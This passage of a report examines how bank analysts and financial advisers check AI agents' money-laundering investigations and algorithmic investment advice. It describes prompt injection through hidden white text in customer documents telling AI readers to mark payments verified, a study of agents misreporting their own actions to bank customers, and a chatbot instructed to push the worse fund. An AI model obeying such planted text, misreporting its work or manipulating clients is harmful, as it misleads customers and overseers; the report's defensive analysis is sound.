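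Ordinary code should check the numbers, because it compares two dates or amounts without error. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested three LLMs on possible matches between bank customers and sanctions lists. The models compared dates of birth correctly in about 98.4% of alerts, which would mean around 160 mistakes in 10,000. Once code has checked the numbers, the reviewer can concentrate on claims that contain none, for example by looking for the phone call in the call log.

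A citation can also lead to a real record that doesn't support the claim. For example, a draft may cite a news report about a fraudster who has the same name as the customer but is a different person. Software can confirm that the name appears in the report, but the reviewer needs a second detail, such as an age or address, to tell whether they are the same person. In October 2026 the consultancy McKinsey described AI as weaker at this kind of judgement, according to CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese news account of its report.

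Missing records are harder to notice, because every statement in the draft may be true. In *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent using GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, traced stolen cryptocurrency in 24 real cases, starting from a few known transfers. On average, 81% of the transfers it reported belonged to the case, but it found only 60% of the case's transfers.

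In the three largest cases, more than 85% of the transfers the AI agent reported were correct, but it found fewer than 2% of the relevant ones. In the theft from the exchange Bybit, it reported 2,085 of nearly 200,000 transfers. A reviewer who checked only the reported transfers would have found few mistakes and missed about 99% of the relevant transfers. The agent was limited to 50 rounds of searching, so a higher limit might have helped.

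In the BadgerDAO case, the agent retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but included only one in its answer, the transfer it had started with, so more searching would not have helped. Some omissions are harmless. In another case, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the agent saw but left out had a value of zero. A bank's alerts usually involve far fewer payments than these thefts, but a bank also sees less, because its records don't include payments at other banks, whereas a public blockchain shows everyone's transfers.

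An empty search result can warn reviewers that an AI agent may have wrongly dismissed a case. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) studied AI agents that investigate computer-security alerts and found that they often dismissed real attacks when their searches returned no records. Its improved system missed 4 of the 10 attacks where at least one search came back empty, but only 3 of the other 215. These numbers are small and come from a different field, but a bank can easily show reviewers every search the agent ran, including those that found nothing.

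The bank can also compare the records in the case with a fixed list for that type of alert. For payments, the opening balance plus money in, minus money out, should equal the closing balance. If it doesn't, the draft has left out a payment.

An LLM may also write a fluent case for one explanation, mentioning only the facts that fit it or leaving a fact that conflicts with it until the last sentence. The reviewer can write down the best rival explanation and name a record that would distinguish between the two.

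Running each case through the model several times can help a bank find doubtful ones. It can then send cases with conflicting answers to an experienced analyst. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, which covers the same McKinsey report as CafeF, gives a range of 72% to 100% for the consistency of repeated runs in published evaluations. Matching answers can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

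A customer's documents may contain instructions to the AI, an attack called prompt injection. A PDF invoice could include a line in white type that tells any AI reader to treat the payment as verified. The reviewer would see a normal invoice, but the AI would read the line. Torres and colleagues mention this risk and recommend cleaning documents before the AI reads them, but they did not test it.

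A bank can display the text that the software extracted next to an image of the page and highlight anything a person could not see. It can also rerun the case several times, leaving out a different customer document each time. If removing one changes the recommendation from closing to escalating, a person should read that document closely. Removing a genuine proof of inheritance would have the same effect, so the test cannot show whether the document is an attack.

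### Checking one case, step by step

Suppose a joinery firm with two employees receives €186,000 from a hotel company in nine payments over six weeks. Within days of each payment, it sends most of the money abroad, €162,000 in all. The system raises an alert, and an AI agent recommends closing it. According to the agent's draft, the firm is refurbishing a hotel and buying timber for the job. The draft cites a contract, two invoices from a foreign timber supplier and a newspaper article about the hotel.

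1. **Read the records before the conclusion.** The screen shows the records that the agent collected but, as in the earlier procedure, not yet the draft or the recommendation. The analyst notes that the money left quickly and that the firm may have done little work for it.
2. **Open each cited record.** The draft now appears. The contract is for €186,000, which matches the nine payments. The invoices are for €97,000 and €65,000, which add up to €162,000. But the €65,000 went to an account that belongs to a different company from the supplier. The newspaper article is about a hotel of the same name in another town.
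3. **Look for what is absent.** The list of searches shows that the agent looked for the supplier in a foreign company register and found nothing, which the draft does not mention. The agent also examined only six weeks of payments. The analyst looks at the whole year and sees that the firm normally spends about €4,000 a month on timber. It has paid no extra wages or van hire during the hotel job.
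4. **Test the innocent explanation.** If the job is real, somebody must have delivered the timber. The analyst asks the firm for delivery documents, as a routine question about the payments and without mentioning suspicion. The firm sends a delivery note for the €97,000 order and a letter from the supplier saying that the other delivery is late. The screen highlights a hidden sentence in the letter that tells AI systems to mark the payment as verified.
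5. **Decide.** The delivery note supports the larger payment, although it could be forged. Nothing reliable supports the smaller one, so the analyst escalates the case. The hidden sentence adds to the suspicion, but the joiner may have forwarded the letter without knowing about it.
6. **Write down the reason.** The analyst writes: "€65,000 went to a company not named on the invoice; supplier not found in register; no proof of delivery." Each point links to its record. The analyst also corrects the draft, because a colleague might otherwise copy the wrong hotel into the SAR, and records which kinds of error it contained so that the bank can count them.

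An analyst who skimmed the draft would probably have missed the problem, because the cited contract and invoices are on file and the totals agree. An analyst with only a few minutes would do best to start with the names on the receiving accounts and the searches that returned nothing, since software can check the sums.

### What banks say they gain

McKinsey claims that AI agents cut human processing time in transaction-monitoring investigations by more than 40% at some banks, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, a news-agency account of another October 2026 McKinsey report. McKinsey's earlier article *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* put the gain at 15% to 20% when AI only assists investigators. The larger gain therefore comes from letting software do more of the investigation, so the reviewer knows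 less about the case.

Four banks describe their results in *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), published by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA). The HKMA supervises the territory's banks and promotes their use of AI.

| Claim from | Reported gain | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, in The Tribune | Over 40% less human processing time | Agents that collect data, analyse it and write reports |
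| McKinsey, earlier article | 15–20% higher productivity | AI that helps investigators with parts of the work |
| Global bank, in HKMA case study | 60% fewer false positives, investigations about 50% faster | Machine-learning risk scores |
| Digital bank, in HKMA case study | 30% more mule accounts detected, 25% fewer monitoring alerts | Software that compares customers' photos |
| Naik and colleagues | "61%" time savings | Six investigators' average rating of 3.06 out of 5 |

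Naik and colleagues calculated the 61% by dividing the average rating by five, not by measuring time. Even the lowest possible rating would have counted as a 20% saving.

The HKMA's case studies describe real uses of AI, but none includes a figure for the time saved by LLM-written cases. A global bank scores customers with machine learning and screens over a billion transactions a month. A regional bank gives each customer a risk score from 0 to 1 and is still testing AI-written investigation reports. A digital bank uses software to look for the same face or background in different customers' photos. The software linked more than 200 accounts by features such as similar furniture.

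A large bank used machine learning to find shell companies, which exist on paper but do little or no business. It investigated 70% of the customers that the model had moved from medium to high risk, and ended its relationship with many of them. Generative AI summarised the warning signs. The bank's decisions to drop customers show that staff agreed with the system, but not how often the system was right, since staff may have relied on those summaries.

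McKinsey's figure needs similar caution. According to CafeF, its results come mainly from projects the consultancy took part in at European banks in 2025 and 2026. McKinsey also has an interest in reporting success. Its claim that AI reports are more complete than analysts' reports is based on predefined checklists. The draft about the joinery firm could have passed such a checklist because it named a supplier, a purpose and a source of funds.

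The saving also depends on how carefully people check. If an investigation takes 60 minutes and AI cuts this to 36, the bank saves 40% of the investigator's time. If a proper review needs 12 minutes more than the bank allowed, the saving falls to 20%. A bank should time the whole process, including corrections and cases that come back from a second reviewer. The bank may also have more cases to handle. In the month-long trial in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302 because the new system detected more mule accounts.

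The banks in these accounts say that people still make the decisions. Commerzbank's former compliance chief, Hans-Georg Beyer, told McKinsey that "all judgments remain with our team". Another Commerzbank manager, Osman Saçarçelik, told Ifrim (2026) that experts must verify AI outputs and remain accountable, and warned against relying too much on those outputs. He thought the most realistic uses of LLMs were preparatory, such as research, policy drafting and regulatory reporting. These statements describe how responsibility is divided, but not how often reviewers reject a recommendation.

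### Can AI check AI?

McKinsey advises banks to devote 30% to 50% of an agent network to quality checks and traceability, so six to ten agents in a network of 20 might do this work. This is attractive partly because human oversight is expensive. In customer-service tasks at banks, it accounts for 70% to 75% of the running cost of an AI agent, according to The Tribune. The share may differ for alert investigations, but a bank could save a lot by replacing reviewers with AI checkers.

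AI checkers also don't get tired late in the day, and they can open every citation in every case. A human reviewer with 40 drafts to read would probably skip some. In the experiment by Torres and colleagues, automated tests roughly halved the remaining errors in numbers and policies.

The main objection is that similar models may make the same mistakes. Suppose 120 of 1,000 drafted statements lack support, and an AI checker catches 80% of these errors. If its mistakes are independent of the drafting model's, 24 errors remain, and a second independent checker would leave about five. But if no similar model can detect half of the errors, and each checker catches 80% of the rest, the first leaves 72 errors and the second still leaves 62. Adding more checkers of the same kind would then cost money and catch few further errors.

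There is little direct evidence on how often different models make the same errors in money-laundering cases. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) ran a related test on AI agents that handled bank customers' requests. Two AI judges from different model families assessed whether the agents had described their actions honestly, and the author checked 100 cases without seeing the judges' answers. The test measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

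The two AI judges agreed well with the author on whether an agent claimed to have done less than it had (agreement of 0.81 and 0.92) or more (0.75 and 0.90). On whether the agent had misled the customer about the status of a request, agreement was 0.09 or less, which is close to chance. Requiring both judges to agree gave 0.81 for claims of having done less, no better than the weaker judge alone. An AI checker can therefore be reliable for one kind of error and nearly useless for another, so a bank has to test it on each.

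The author also corrected nine of the human answers because the first coding sheet, like the AI judges' first instructions, left out an identity check that the bank had already run. A person given only the same information as the AI can therefore make the same mistake.

In the system that Naik and colleagues describe, the validation agent relies partly on the other agents' findings. If those agents never retrieve a payment, a draft that omits it may look consistent to the validation agent. A human reviewer who reads only the same bundle has the same problem. Either would do better with direct access to the account, as the analyst had in the joinery case.

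Code can reasonably check numbers and citations, while a different model tests whether each record supports the claim it is cited for. Human reviewers can then focus on missing records, rival explanations and the identity of the people involved. They should look especially at alerts that the AI recommends closing. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* recommends drawing human review samples from the dismissed alerts, much like below-threshold testing.

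## Having an adviser check algorithmic advice

An adviser can ask a client almost anything, while an analyst checking a laundering case must be careful what they ask the customer. The client's answers often determine whether a recommendation is suitable, so an adviser who only rereads the questionnaire gives up the main advantage a person has over the software.

### The adviser's procedure

The check works best before the client has seen the recommendation, since a client who has already accepted a plan may defend it.

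1. Confirm the client's facts. The adviser goes through the answers with the client before opening the recommendation, and asks what else they may have to pay for, who depends on their income and what they own at other firms. The adviser then notes roughly how much of the money could go into shares.
2. Compare the recommendation with the client's aims. Each sum needs a purpose and a date, and money with an early date should not depend on share prices.
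3. Test the client's capacity for loss. The adviser works out in euros what a large fall in the market would leave, and whether that would still pay for the aims.
4. Add the existing holdings. A fund of bank shares may suit many clients but not one who works for a bank and already owns its shares.
5. Look for conflicts of interest. The adviser checks whether the software considered other firms' products, what the recommended product earns for the firm, and whether a cheaper one would do the same job.
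6. Approve, change or reject the recommendation. If a fact was wrong, the adviser corrects it in the client's record and runs the software again, so that the error does not return at the next review.
7. Record why, in one sentence that names the deciding fact and its source. An approval needs the same sentence as a change.

The first step is worth the time even if the client filled in the form carefully, because people may answer the same question differently at different times. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) audits LLMs' financial advice using people's repeated answers about risk tolerance, and shows that the same person can receive different advice when their answers differ. An adviser can ask whether the client has a good reason for a new answer or just read the question differently.

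Suitable advice must also fit both a client's willingness to take risks and their capacity for risk, which depends on their wealth, how long they can invest and how soon they might need cash. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that LLMs based their investment advice mainly on a single input and largely ignored income, timeline and access to cash. Such advice can match what the client said about risk and still be unsuitable.

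Advisers can check in the fifth step whether their own investments are biasing their advice. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) surveyed 190 advisers at private banks in Western Europe. Advisers who held more stocks had clients who also held more, though the link was weaker among older and more experienced advisers. The link might partly arise because adventurous clients choose adventurous advisers. But advisers with riskier portfolios were also more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to fictional clients, who had not chosen their adviser. An adviser who wants to raise a client's share of stocks should therefore have a reason based on the client's situation.

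### A client who answered every question correctly

Marta, a 58-year-old pharmacist, has €150,000 in savings. She writes in the bank's online questionnaire that the money is for her retirement in nine years, that she has a steady income and no debts, and that she would not sell if markets fell. The software recommends 70% shares and 30% bonds. Her answers are true and consistent, so a reviewer who saw only the file would probably approve.

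At the meeting, the adviser asks Marta whether she expects to pay for anything large before she retires. Marta mentions that she and her brother own their mother's house, and that she has agreed to buy his half for €90,000 when their mother moves into a care home, probably within two years. She had left this off the form because it asked about her investments, and she thinks of the house as a family matter.

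If shares fell by 30% before then and bonds kept their value, Marta would have €118,500. After paying her brother, she would have €28,500 for her retirement instead of €60,000. The adviser moves the €90,000 into a savings account and keeps the 70/30 mix for the rest. The same fall would then leave her €47,400 for her retirement.

The adviser also notices that the software has put the shares in the bank's own fund, which charges 1.4% a year. A similar fund from another firm charges 0.3%, which would save Marta about €460 a year on €42,000 of shares. The adviser switches to the cheaper fund and writes: "Client expects to pay €90,000 for brother's half of house within two years (meeting, 4 May); sum moved to savings, rest invested as recommended in a cheaper fund."

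This conversation costs more than reading a file. In the earlier advice example, a review cost €30 of the adviser's time and corrected half of the errors. Suppose a conversation doubles that cost and raises the correction rate to 75%. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, the average gain from each check rises from €29 to €49. If the conversation raises the correction rate only to 60%, the gain falls to €19, and the shorter review is better for the firm. The adviser therefore has to spend the conversation on questions that the form leaves out.

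### The savings-bank experiment

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested an adviser's check at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was exploring whether to let customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from a platform where people lend to each other. It used seven facts about each loan, such as the size, the interest rate and the borrower's income, to predict whether the borrower would default. On loans it had not seen, the model was right 73% of the time. It rated each loan on a seven-level risk scale and recommended investing if the expected payoff was higher than that of keeping the money.

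In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each judged ten loans drawn at random from a set of 24. They rated the risk and recommended whether to invest, then saw the model's risk rating and answered again. The researchers withheld the model's recommendation so that the bankers would think about the rating and not simply copy a yes or no. Each banker could earn €10 for a correct recommendation from each round.

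After seeing the model's rating, the bankers moved closer to it. The average gap between their ratings and the model's fell from about 1.4 levels to 0.9. Their recommendations matched the model's 70% of the time, about 12 percentage points more than before. Their final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

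With only 27 bankers, the result is consistent with them being anywhere from about 8 points worse than the model to 2 points better. It therefore doesn't prove that they were as good as the model, but it makes a large improvement unlikely.

The bankers also had little chance to add anything, because they had the same seven facts as the model and could not meet or question the borrower. The experiment did not test whether an adviser could find the equivalent of Marta's house.

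### What customers did with the advice

In October and November 2021, research assistants approached customers in two branches and gave each €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. Customers decided once without advice and once with it. At least one in ten would receive the real outcome of one randomly chosen decision. The researchers excluded seven people who gave the same answer throughout, leaving 130.

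The researchers showed 45 customers the model's advice, credited to an AI. Another 42 received advice credited to a banker who had worked with the AI. For each loan, this was the advice bankers gave most often after seeing the model's rating. The last 43 received the bankers' advice with no mention of the AI.

The model and the bankers were each right about seven of the ten loans, but not the same seven:

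| Number of loans | Model's recommendation | Bankers' recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Right | Right |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | Right | Wrong |

The bankers therefore corrected one of the model's three errors and wrongly changed one of its seven right answers. Seven of the ten borrowers repaid, so recommending investment in every loan would also have been right seven times out of ten.

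On four loans, the banker with AI and the AI alone gave the same recommendation and risk rating. Customers followed the advice in 79.2% of these decisions when it came from the banker with AI and 68.3% when it came from the AI alone. Yang and colleagues then used a statistical method called regression to adjust for differences between customers, such as age and their first decisions. Each figure in the table shows how much more often, in percentage points, customers followed the advice when a banker was involved.

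| Comparison | Extra decisions that followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Branches, four loans with identical advice | 10.9 |
| Branches, regression | 15.5 |
| Branches, regression, riskier loans | 21.3 |
| Branches, regression, less risky loans | 9.4 (not significant) |
| Online follow-up, all ten loans | 6 (p = 0.08) |
| Online follow-up, regression | 7.1 |

The regression covers 869 decisions on all ten loans, but it compares customers who saw the same advice about the same loan. The estimate of 15.5 points therefore depends on the four loans with identical advice, and that advice was right on all four. The other six loans only help to measure the influence of things like age.

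Customers followed the banker's advice about as often whether or not they knew the banker had used AI. This counts against the idea that customers valued combining two judgements, since those who didn't know about the AI thought they had heard from only one adviser.

Part of the effect may come from how the researchers described the advisers. They assured participants that the banker's pay was linked to the customer's interest and gave the banker no reason to mislead, but they gave no equivalent assurance about the AI. Yang and colleagues addressed this in July and August 2024 with an online experiment on German speakers, 87 of whom they kept in the analysis. The two descriptions were now similar, both groups received identical advice, and everyone learned that it was right about 70% of the time. The effect remained but was about half as large, although the difference between the two experiments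 was not significant.

The online participants had expected a banker working alone to be right 65% of the time, an AI 69% and a banker with AI 76%. These beliefs did not explain who followed the advice. Yang and colleagues concluded that a banker's involvement made people feel more secure and comfortable relying on the advice, particularly when they were unsure of their own decisions. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the effect itself, because the effect fell only from 7.1 to 5.9 points when the regression took these feelings into account, leaving most of it unexplained.

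### Did customers gain?

Yang and colleagues estimated that the banker's involvement raised customers' final payoff by 44.92%. The estimate uses the logarithm of the payoff, which gives great weight to avoiding a total loss, so it does not mean that customers ended up with 45% more money. If a customer keeps €100 on each of nine loans and loses €100 on the tenth, avoiding that loss raises the average payoff from €90 to €100. That is an increase of 11%, but the increase is 59% on the logarithmic measure.

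The gain came entirely from the loans with higher risk ratings. Only two of the four loans with identical advice had such ratings. In both cases the advice was not to invest, and the borrower defaulted. The welfare result therefore shows only that customers followed a correct warning more often when it came from a banker.

Across all ten loans, the advice looks less useful. Customers' decisions would have paid an average of €115.2 per loan across the three groups before they received the advice and €110.8 afterwards. Based on the published loan terms, following the advice exactly would have earned €107.5 per loan with the model's advice and €111.2 with the bankers'. Both sources advised against the most profitable loan, which would have turned €100 into €231. Customers who wanted the highest average return would have done better to ignore the advice, though it did make the results less variable,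 and a cautious customer might accept a lower average for that.

### The same effect with bad advice

A banker's name on the advice helps customers only if the advice is good. Suppose the name leads customers to follow 15 more of every 100 recommendations, whether right or wrong. If 70% of the recommendations are right, customers follow 10 or 11 more right ones and 4 or 5 more wrong ones. If only 40% are right, they follow 6 more right ones and 9 more wrong ones. Yang and colleagues warn of this danger, but their estimate from the branches cannot show how large it is because it comes only from loans on which the advice was right.

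Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, did test persuasion in both directions. They asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of right choices by over 20 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The effect was just as strong when the chatbot appeared to come from a bank with a disclosed interest in the choice, so telling clients about a conflict of interest may do little to protect them.

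In that experiment, people who were paid to promote a fund were less persuasive than the chatbot, which seems to contradict the German result. But the German customers read a fixed recommendation from either source, while a chatbot can keep answering a client's objections. The wording of advice also matters. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), an experiment with 285 US adults, varied the style of financial advice separately from its label. An "expert" label made the source seem more knowledgeable, but style had more influence on how people judged the message and its safety. They preferred advice in an expert's style even when it carried no label. Participants rated written scenarios and had no money at stake.

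Telling clients that "an adviser has checked this" is persuasive, so a firm that says it should know how many errors its advisers correct. If they approve nearly everything unread, clients may accept a bad recommendation that they would have hesitated over had it come from a computer alone.

### What advisers use language models for

Advisers now use LLMs themselves, mostly for tasks other than deciding what to recommend. About two-thirds of 527 US advisers surveyed in 2025 used generative AI, mainly for internal tasks such as summarising meetings, according to InvestmentNews' *Financial advisors weigh AI upside against demand for human advice* (2026). Morningstar's *Retirement Plan Advisors and AI* describes a survey of 338 people who advise employers on workplace pension plans. Of these, 72% used AI for meeting notes at least experimentally, and 69% for drafting client emails, but 64% avoided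 it for the documents that record how they meet their legal duties to the plan.

Morgan Stanley's Debrief is an example of the first kind of tool. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), it turns a client meeting into notes, a list of actions, an editable follow-up email and an entry in the client's record.

Summarizing meetings is probably not a low-stakes use, although Morningstar's article treats it as one. If a summary of Marta's meeting left out her brother's half of the house, the client record would go back to showing only her retirement in nine years. The next recommendation would repeat the error, and the next adviser would have no reason to ask about the house. The adviser should read the notes on the day of the meeting, while they still remember it, and check sums, dates and people first. The follow-up email can also list the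 facts that affect the advice and ask the client to correct any mistakes.

### Errors in the models' advice

Errors can enter while an LLM is interviewing the client. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) compared how well LLM advisers and a human expert learned investors' preferences through conversation. The LLMs were effective most of the time, but they were 40.5% less accurate than the expert for risk-taking investors. They sometimes invented preferences because earlier parts of the conversation overrode what the investor had said. Other errors began with investors who described their own wishes wrongly. An adviser who reads only the LLM's summary cannot tell these two kinds of error apart, and needs to read the transcript or spend a few minutes with the client.

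Arithmetic is the easiest task to take away from the LLM. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) describes systems in which the LLM interprets the question and explains the answer, while ordinary calculators and planning software do the calculations. The adviser can then concentrate on checking that the right numbers were entered.

Older tests of chatbots show why an adviser's check matters. Gies College of Business (2026) reports that an experienced planner assessed ChatGPT-4.0's advice on 21 scenarios and found fewer mathematical errors than with version 3.5 and a better grasp of risk management. Both models are long out of date, and one planner's opinion is limited evidence. *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did* (Taylor, 2026) describes a more recent comparison of chatbots with certified planners. The chatbots often gave sound guidance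 but frequently failed to address clients' personal circumstances and emotions, a result that will probably hold up longer. The published summary comes from the CFP Board, which certifies planners and has an interest in that conclusion.

An adviser's check on tax advice can quickly pay for itself. In The Daily Upside's *Most Retail Investors Are Using AI. Advisors Are Getting Worried*, a planner says an inexperienced tax preparer used AI to advise one of her clients. She checked everything he had recommended and found it wrong. Following his advice would have cost the client hundreds to thousands of dollars. This single anecdote doesn't show how often such errors happen.

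Other differences between LLMs and advisers are not clearly errors. Baeckström and Matkovskyy gave ChatGPT and Gemini the same ten fictional clients they had given 190 advisers, and asked the models to choose one of seven portfolios, ranked from safest to riskiest, for each client. The advisers' average choice was 3.68. When the models were given no information about the advisers, ChatGPT's average choice was 0.19 levels safer and Gemini's was 1.15 levels safer. Baeckström and Matkovskyy estimate that the LLMs' safer choices would leave clients with roughly 1% to 7% less money after 20 years, and conclude that these choices harm clients who want growth.

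This is a fair concern for a young client with a secure income. But the comparison uses the advisers' recommendations as the standard, and the same research found that advisers tended to recommend what they owned themselves. The fictional clients had no correct portfolio, so the gap could mean that the models were too cautious, the advisers were too bold, or both. An adviser who sees a safer recommendation than expected should check the client's time horizon and capacity for loss before raising the risk.

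The researchers also gave the models the adviser's own age, sex and portfolio. Gemini then tended to recommend portfolios like the adviser's, especially the riskiest ones, while ChatGPT did not. A firm can avoid this by keeping its advisers' personal details out of the prompt.

### Time saved

Planners say that AI saves time, but the evidence is mostly their own impressions. EdexLive's *Eight in ten financial planners expect AI adoption within a year* reports a global survey of over 8,000 planners in which 93% felt more efficient and 49% said they could serve more clients, but neither figure measures hours saved. In Morningstar's *Advisors Are Using AI Everywhere. Is It Actually Creating Value?*, note-taking was the only use that advisers consistently rated as most valuable. Most saw little benefit for core work such as planning around a client's goals.

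Business figures are consistent with this but do not prove it. InvestmentNews' *AI adoption at RIAs boosts advisor productivity, not pink slips* compares large US advisory firms that disclosed their use of AI with firms of the same size that did not. In the year to April 2026, the money managed per adviser grew by a median of 22% at firms that disclosed using AI and 12% at the others. The researchers cautioned against crediting AI with the whole gap. Firms that adopt AI early may also be better run or spend more on winning clients.

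Checking algorithmic advice uses up some of the time it saves. In a survey of 270 chief financial officers, finance teams spent 26% of their working week checking AI output, according to ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop*. The survey came from Datarails, which sells software to finance departments, and did not cover advisers. Lower prices may also offset the benefit to advisers, since Morningstar found that investors expect to pay less when AI has helped their adviser.

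A controlled trial registered in May 2026 could replace some of these impressions with evidence. *Leveraging Technology to Enhance Access to Financial Advice* (d'Astous and Voigt, 2026) randomly assigns Canadian financial planners to advise hypothetical clients with or without generative AI. Customers then receive either no advice or advice from a planner, a planner using AI, or AI alone. The researchers wanted about 1,000 planners but could not recruit that many. In November 2026 they added self-described financial advisers from an online survey platform, and they now hope for about 100 in each group. They had published no results by then.

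With groups that small, the trial will probably detect only large differences. The planners will also receive a short profile of each client, giving age, gender and risk preference, and will not be able to ask about other circumstances, such as a mother's house.

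## Giving algorithmic advice without an adviser

A robo-adviser can sell an investment without a human adviser, so the client may be the only person who sees a recommendation before it takes effect. Clients know about their own divorces, debts and plans, but many know little about investing. The firm remains responsible for suitability even if the client clicks "accept", so it needs to know how many errors its clients catch before it relies on clients to check recommendations.

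### Whether clients notice a wrong recommendation

French law requires firms that sell life insurance, a common way to save in France, to explain why a contract suits the client. In *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) tested whether such explanations help, using a simplified robo-adviser they built called Robex. Robex scores answers on topics such as the client's aim, time horizon, wealth and experience, using rules based on discussions with ACPR supervisors (Bertrand, *Towards Informed Decision-making*).

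*Quel degré de contrôle* (Bertrand, 2023) describes the experiment, which divided 256 participants into eight groups of 32. Four groups received a recommendation that fitted their profile, and four received a wrong one. In each set of four, one group saw no explanation, one saw a fixed chart, one an adjustable chart and one a conversation. Participants then said whether the recommendation seemed to suit them and answered test questions, such as how risky it was on a scale from 1 to 5.

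Explanations based on the client's characteristics improved neither understanding nor appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. The conversational version made people trust the recommendations more, sometimes to their detriment. People who received a wrong recommendation understood it less well but did not necessarily reject it.

A likely reason is that the explanation gave clients nothing to compare the recommendation with. If the explanation for recommending 80% shares is that the client has ten years to invest, the client can confirm the ten years without knowing whether 80% is reasonable. In the maze experiment described earlier, the explanation helped because anyone could see when the route went through a wall.

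With 32 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. If about half of each group accepts the advice, two groups must differ by roughly 25 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The participants also weren't buying a contract, so they may have read less carefully than real clients.

Explanations can still be useful to a supervisor because they leave a written record of the firm's reasons. This is a good reason to keep them, but it does not justify treating the client as a check on the advice.

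### A trial with real savings contracts

*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a much larger test at a leading French robo-adviser. Over 105 days, 3,856 people signed 4,645 savings contracts. The software gave each client a risk score from 2 (15% shares) to 10 (100% shares), which clients could accept or change.

The researchers randomly chose which clients would also see a bar chart of how people with the same score typically rated on investment horizon, need for cash, attitude to risk and financial capacity. Clients accepted the recommended score in 55.3% of contracts with the chart and 54.6% without it. The true effect probably lies between a fall of about 2 percentage points and a rise of about 3.5, so the chart made little difference to acceptance.

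Clients who changed the score mostly took more risk. They chose a higher score in 1,645 contracts and a lower one in 448, so over a third of all contracts were riskier than the firm recommended. Among clients who rejected a score of 8, which meant 70% shares, nearly three-quarters chose 100% shares. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suggest that many clients had already decided what they wanted.

Nobody knows which recommendations were right, so the trial cannot show whether clients corrected the software or ignored good advice. But if the software recommends too little risk about as often as too much, clients who raise the risk nearly four times as often as they lower it will make many recommendations worse.

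The trial also covers only signed contracts, so it leaves out anyone who gave up after seeing the chart. The chart described a typical client, so it gave people little help in finding a mistake in their own data. The researchers did not preregister the study, because of confidentiality and the firm's timetable.

Firms have a reason to let clients change automated recommendations. The Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* cites research showing that people rely more on automated advice when they keep some control, but warns that clients' changes may make the advice less effective.

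### When a chatbot promotes the worse fund

A chatbot can answer a client's questions, but it can also argue for the wrong product. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, participants chose how much of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. For an investment of x units, a purchase fee of b and a final charge of a, the client keeps this much of each purchase, before the index moves:

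(x − b) × (1 − a)

A client who invests 100 units keeps 89.2 in the first fund and 91.2 in the second. A client who invests 50 keeps 43.7 in the first and 42.7 in the second. The index affects both funds equally, so the better choice depends only on the amount invested. The first fund is better below about 67 units, and the second is better above that.

The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, received instructions to promote one fund, chosen at random. The table shows how many participants chose the better fund.

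| Source of advice | When it promoted the better fund | When it promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a neutral label | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot labelled as the client's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary people paid to promote a fund | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-described financial advisers paid to promote a fund | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. When the researchers asked the model to identify the better fund, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice came from its instructions, not from poor arithmetic. At these rates, the neutral chatbot would leave clients better off than no advice only if it promoted the better fund to more than about 55% of them.

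The chatbot's bad advice also affected people who could choose well on their own. Those who invested at least 67 units chose the better fund 88% of the time without advice, but only 48% of the time when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

Someone who invested all 100 units lost only about six pence on average by choosing the worse fund, so some participants may have accepted the chatbot's advice to save effort. Real savers stand to lose more and may check more carefully, but they also face more complicated products, which are harder to check.

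Misled clients may not complain. Participants rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at an average of 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that a firm could audit the advice when satisfaction is unusually low, but a firm that reviewed only the advice given to unhappy clients would probably miss most of the bad advice.

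### How suitable the models' own advice is

LLMs that haven't been told to sell anything often give sensible general advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write their own requests for advice. They sent these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers throughout their lives. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

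Nearly everyone in the simulation had over $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many of the people surveyed had little saved at any age. Nearly all the simulated people also invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and held fewer shares after age 45.

The advice was weaker on details. After a job loss, it recommended sharp spending cuts even to people with enough savings to avoid them. It also rarely told people to rebalance their investments after prices changed. The simulation left out insurance, housing and debt, where mistakes may be more serious.

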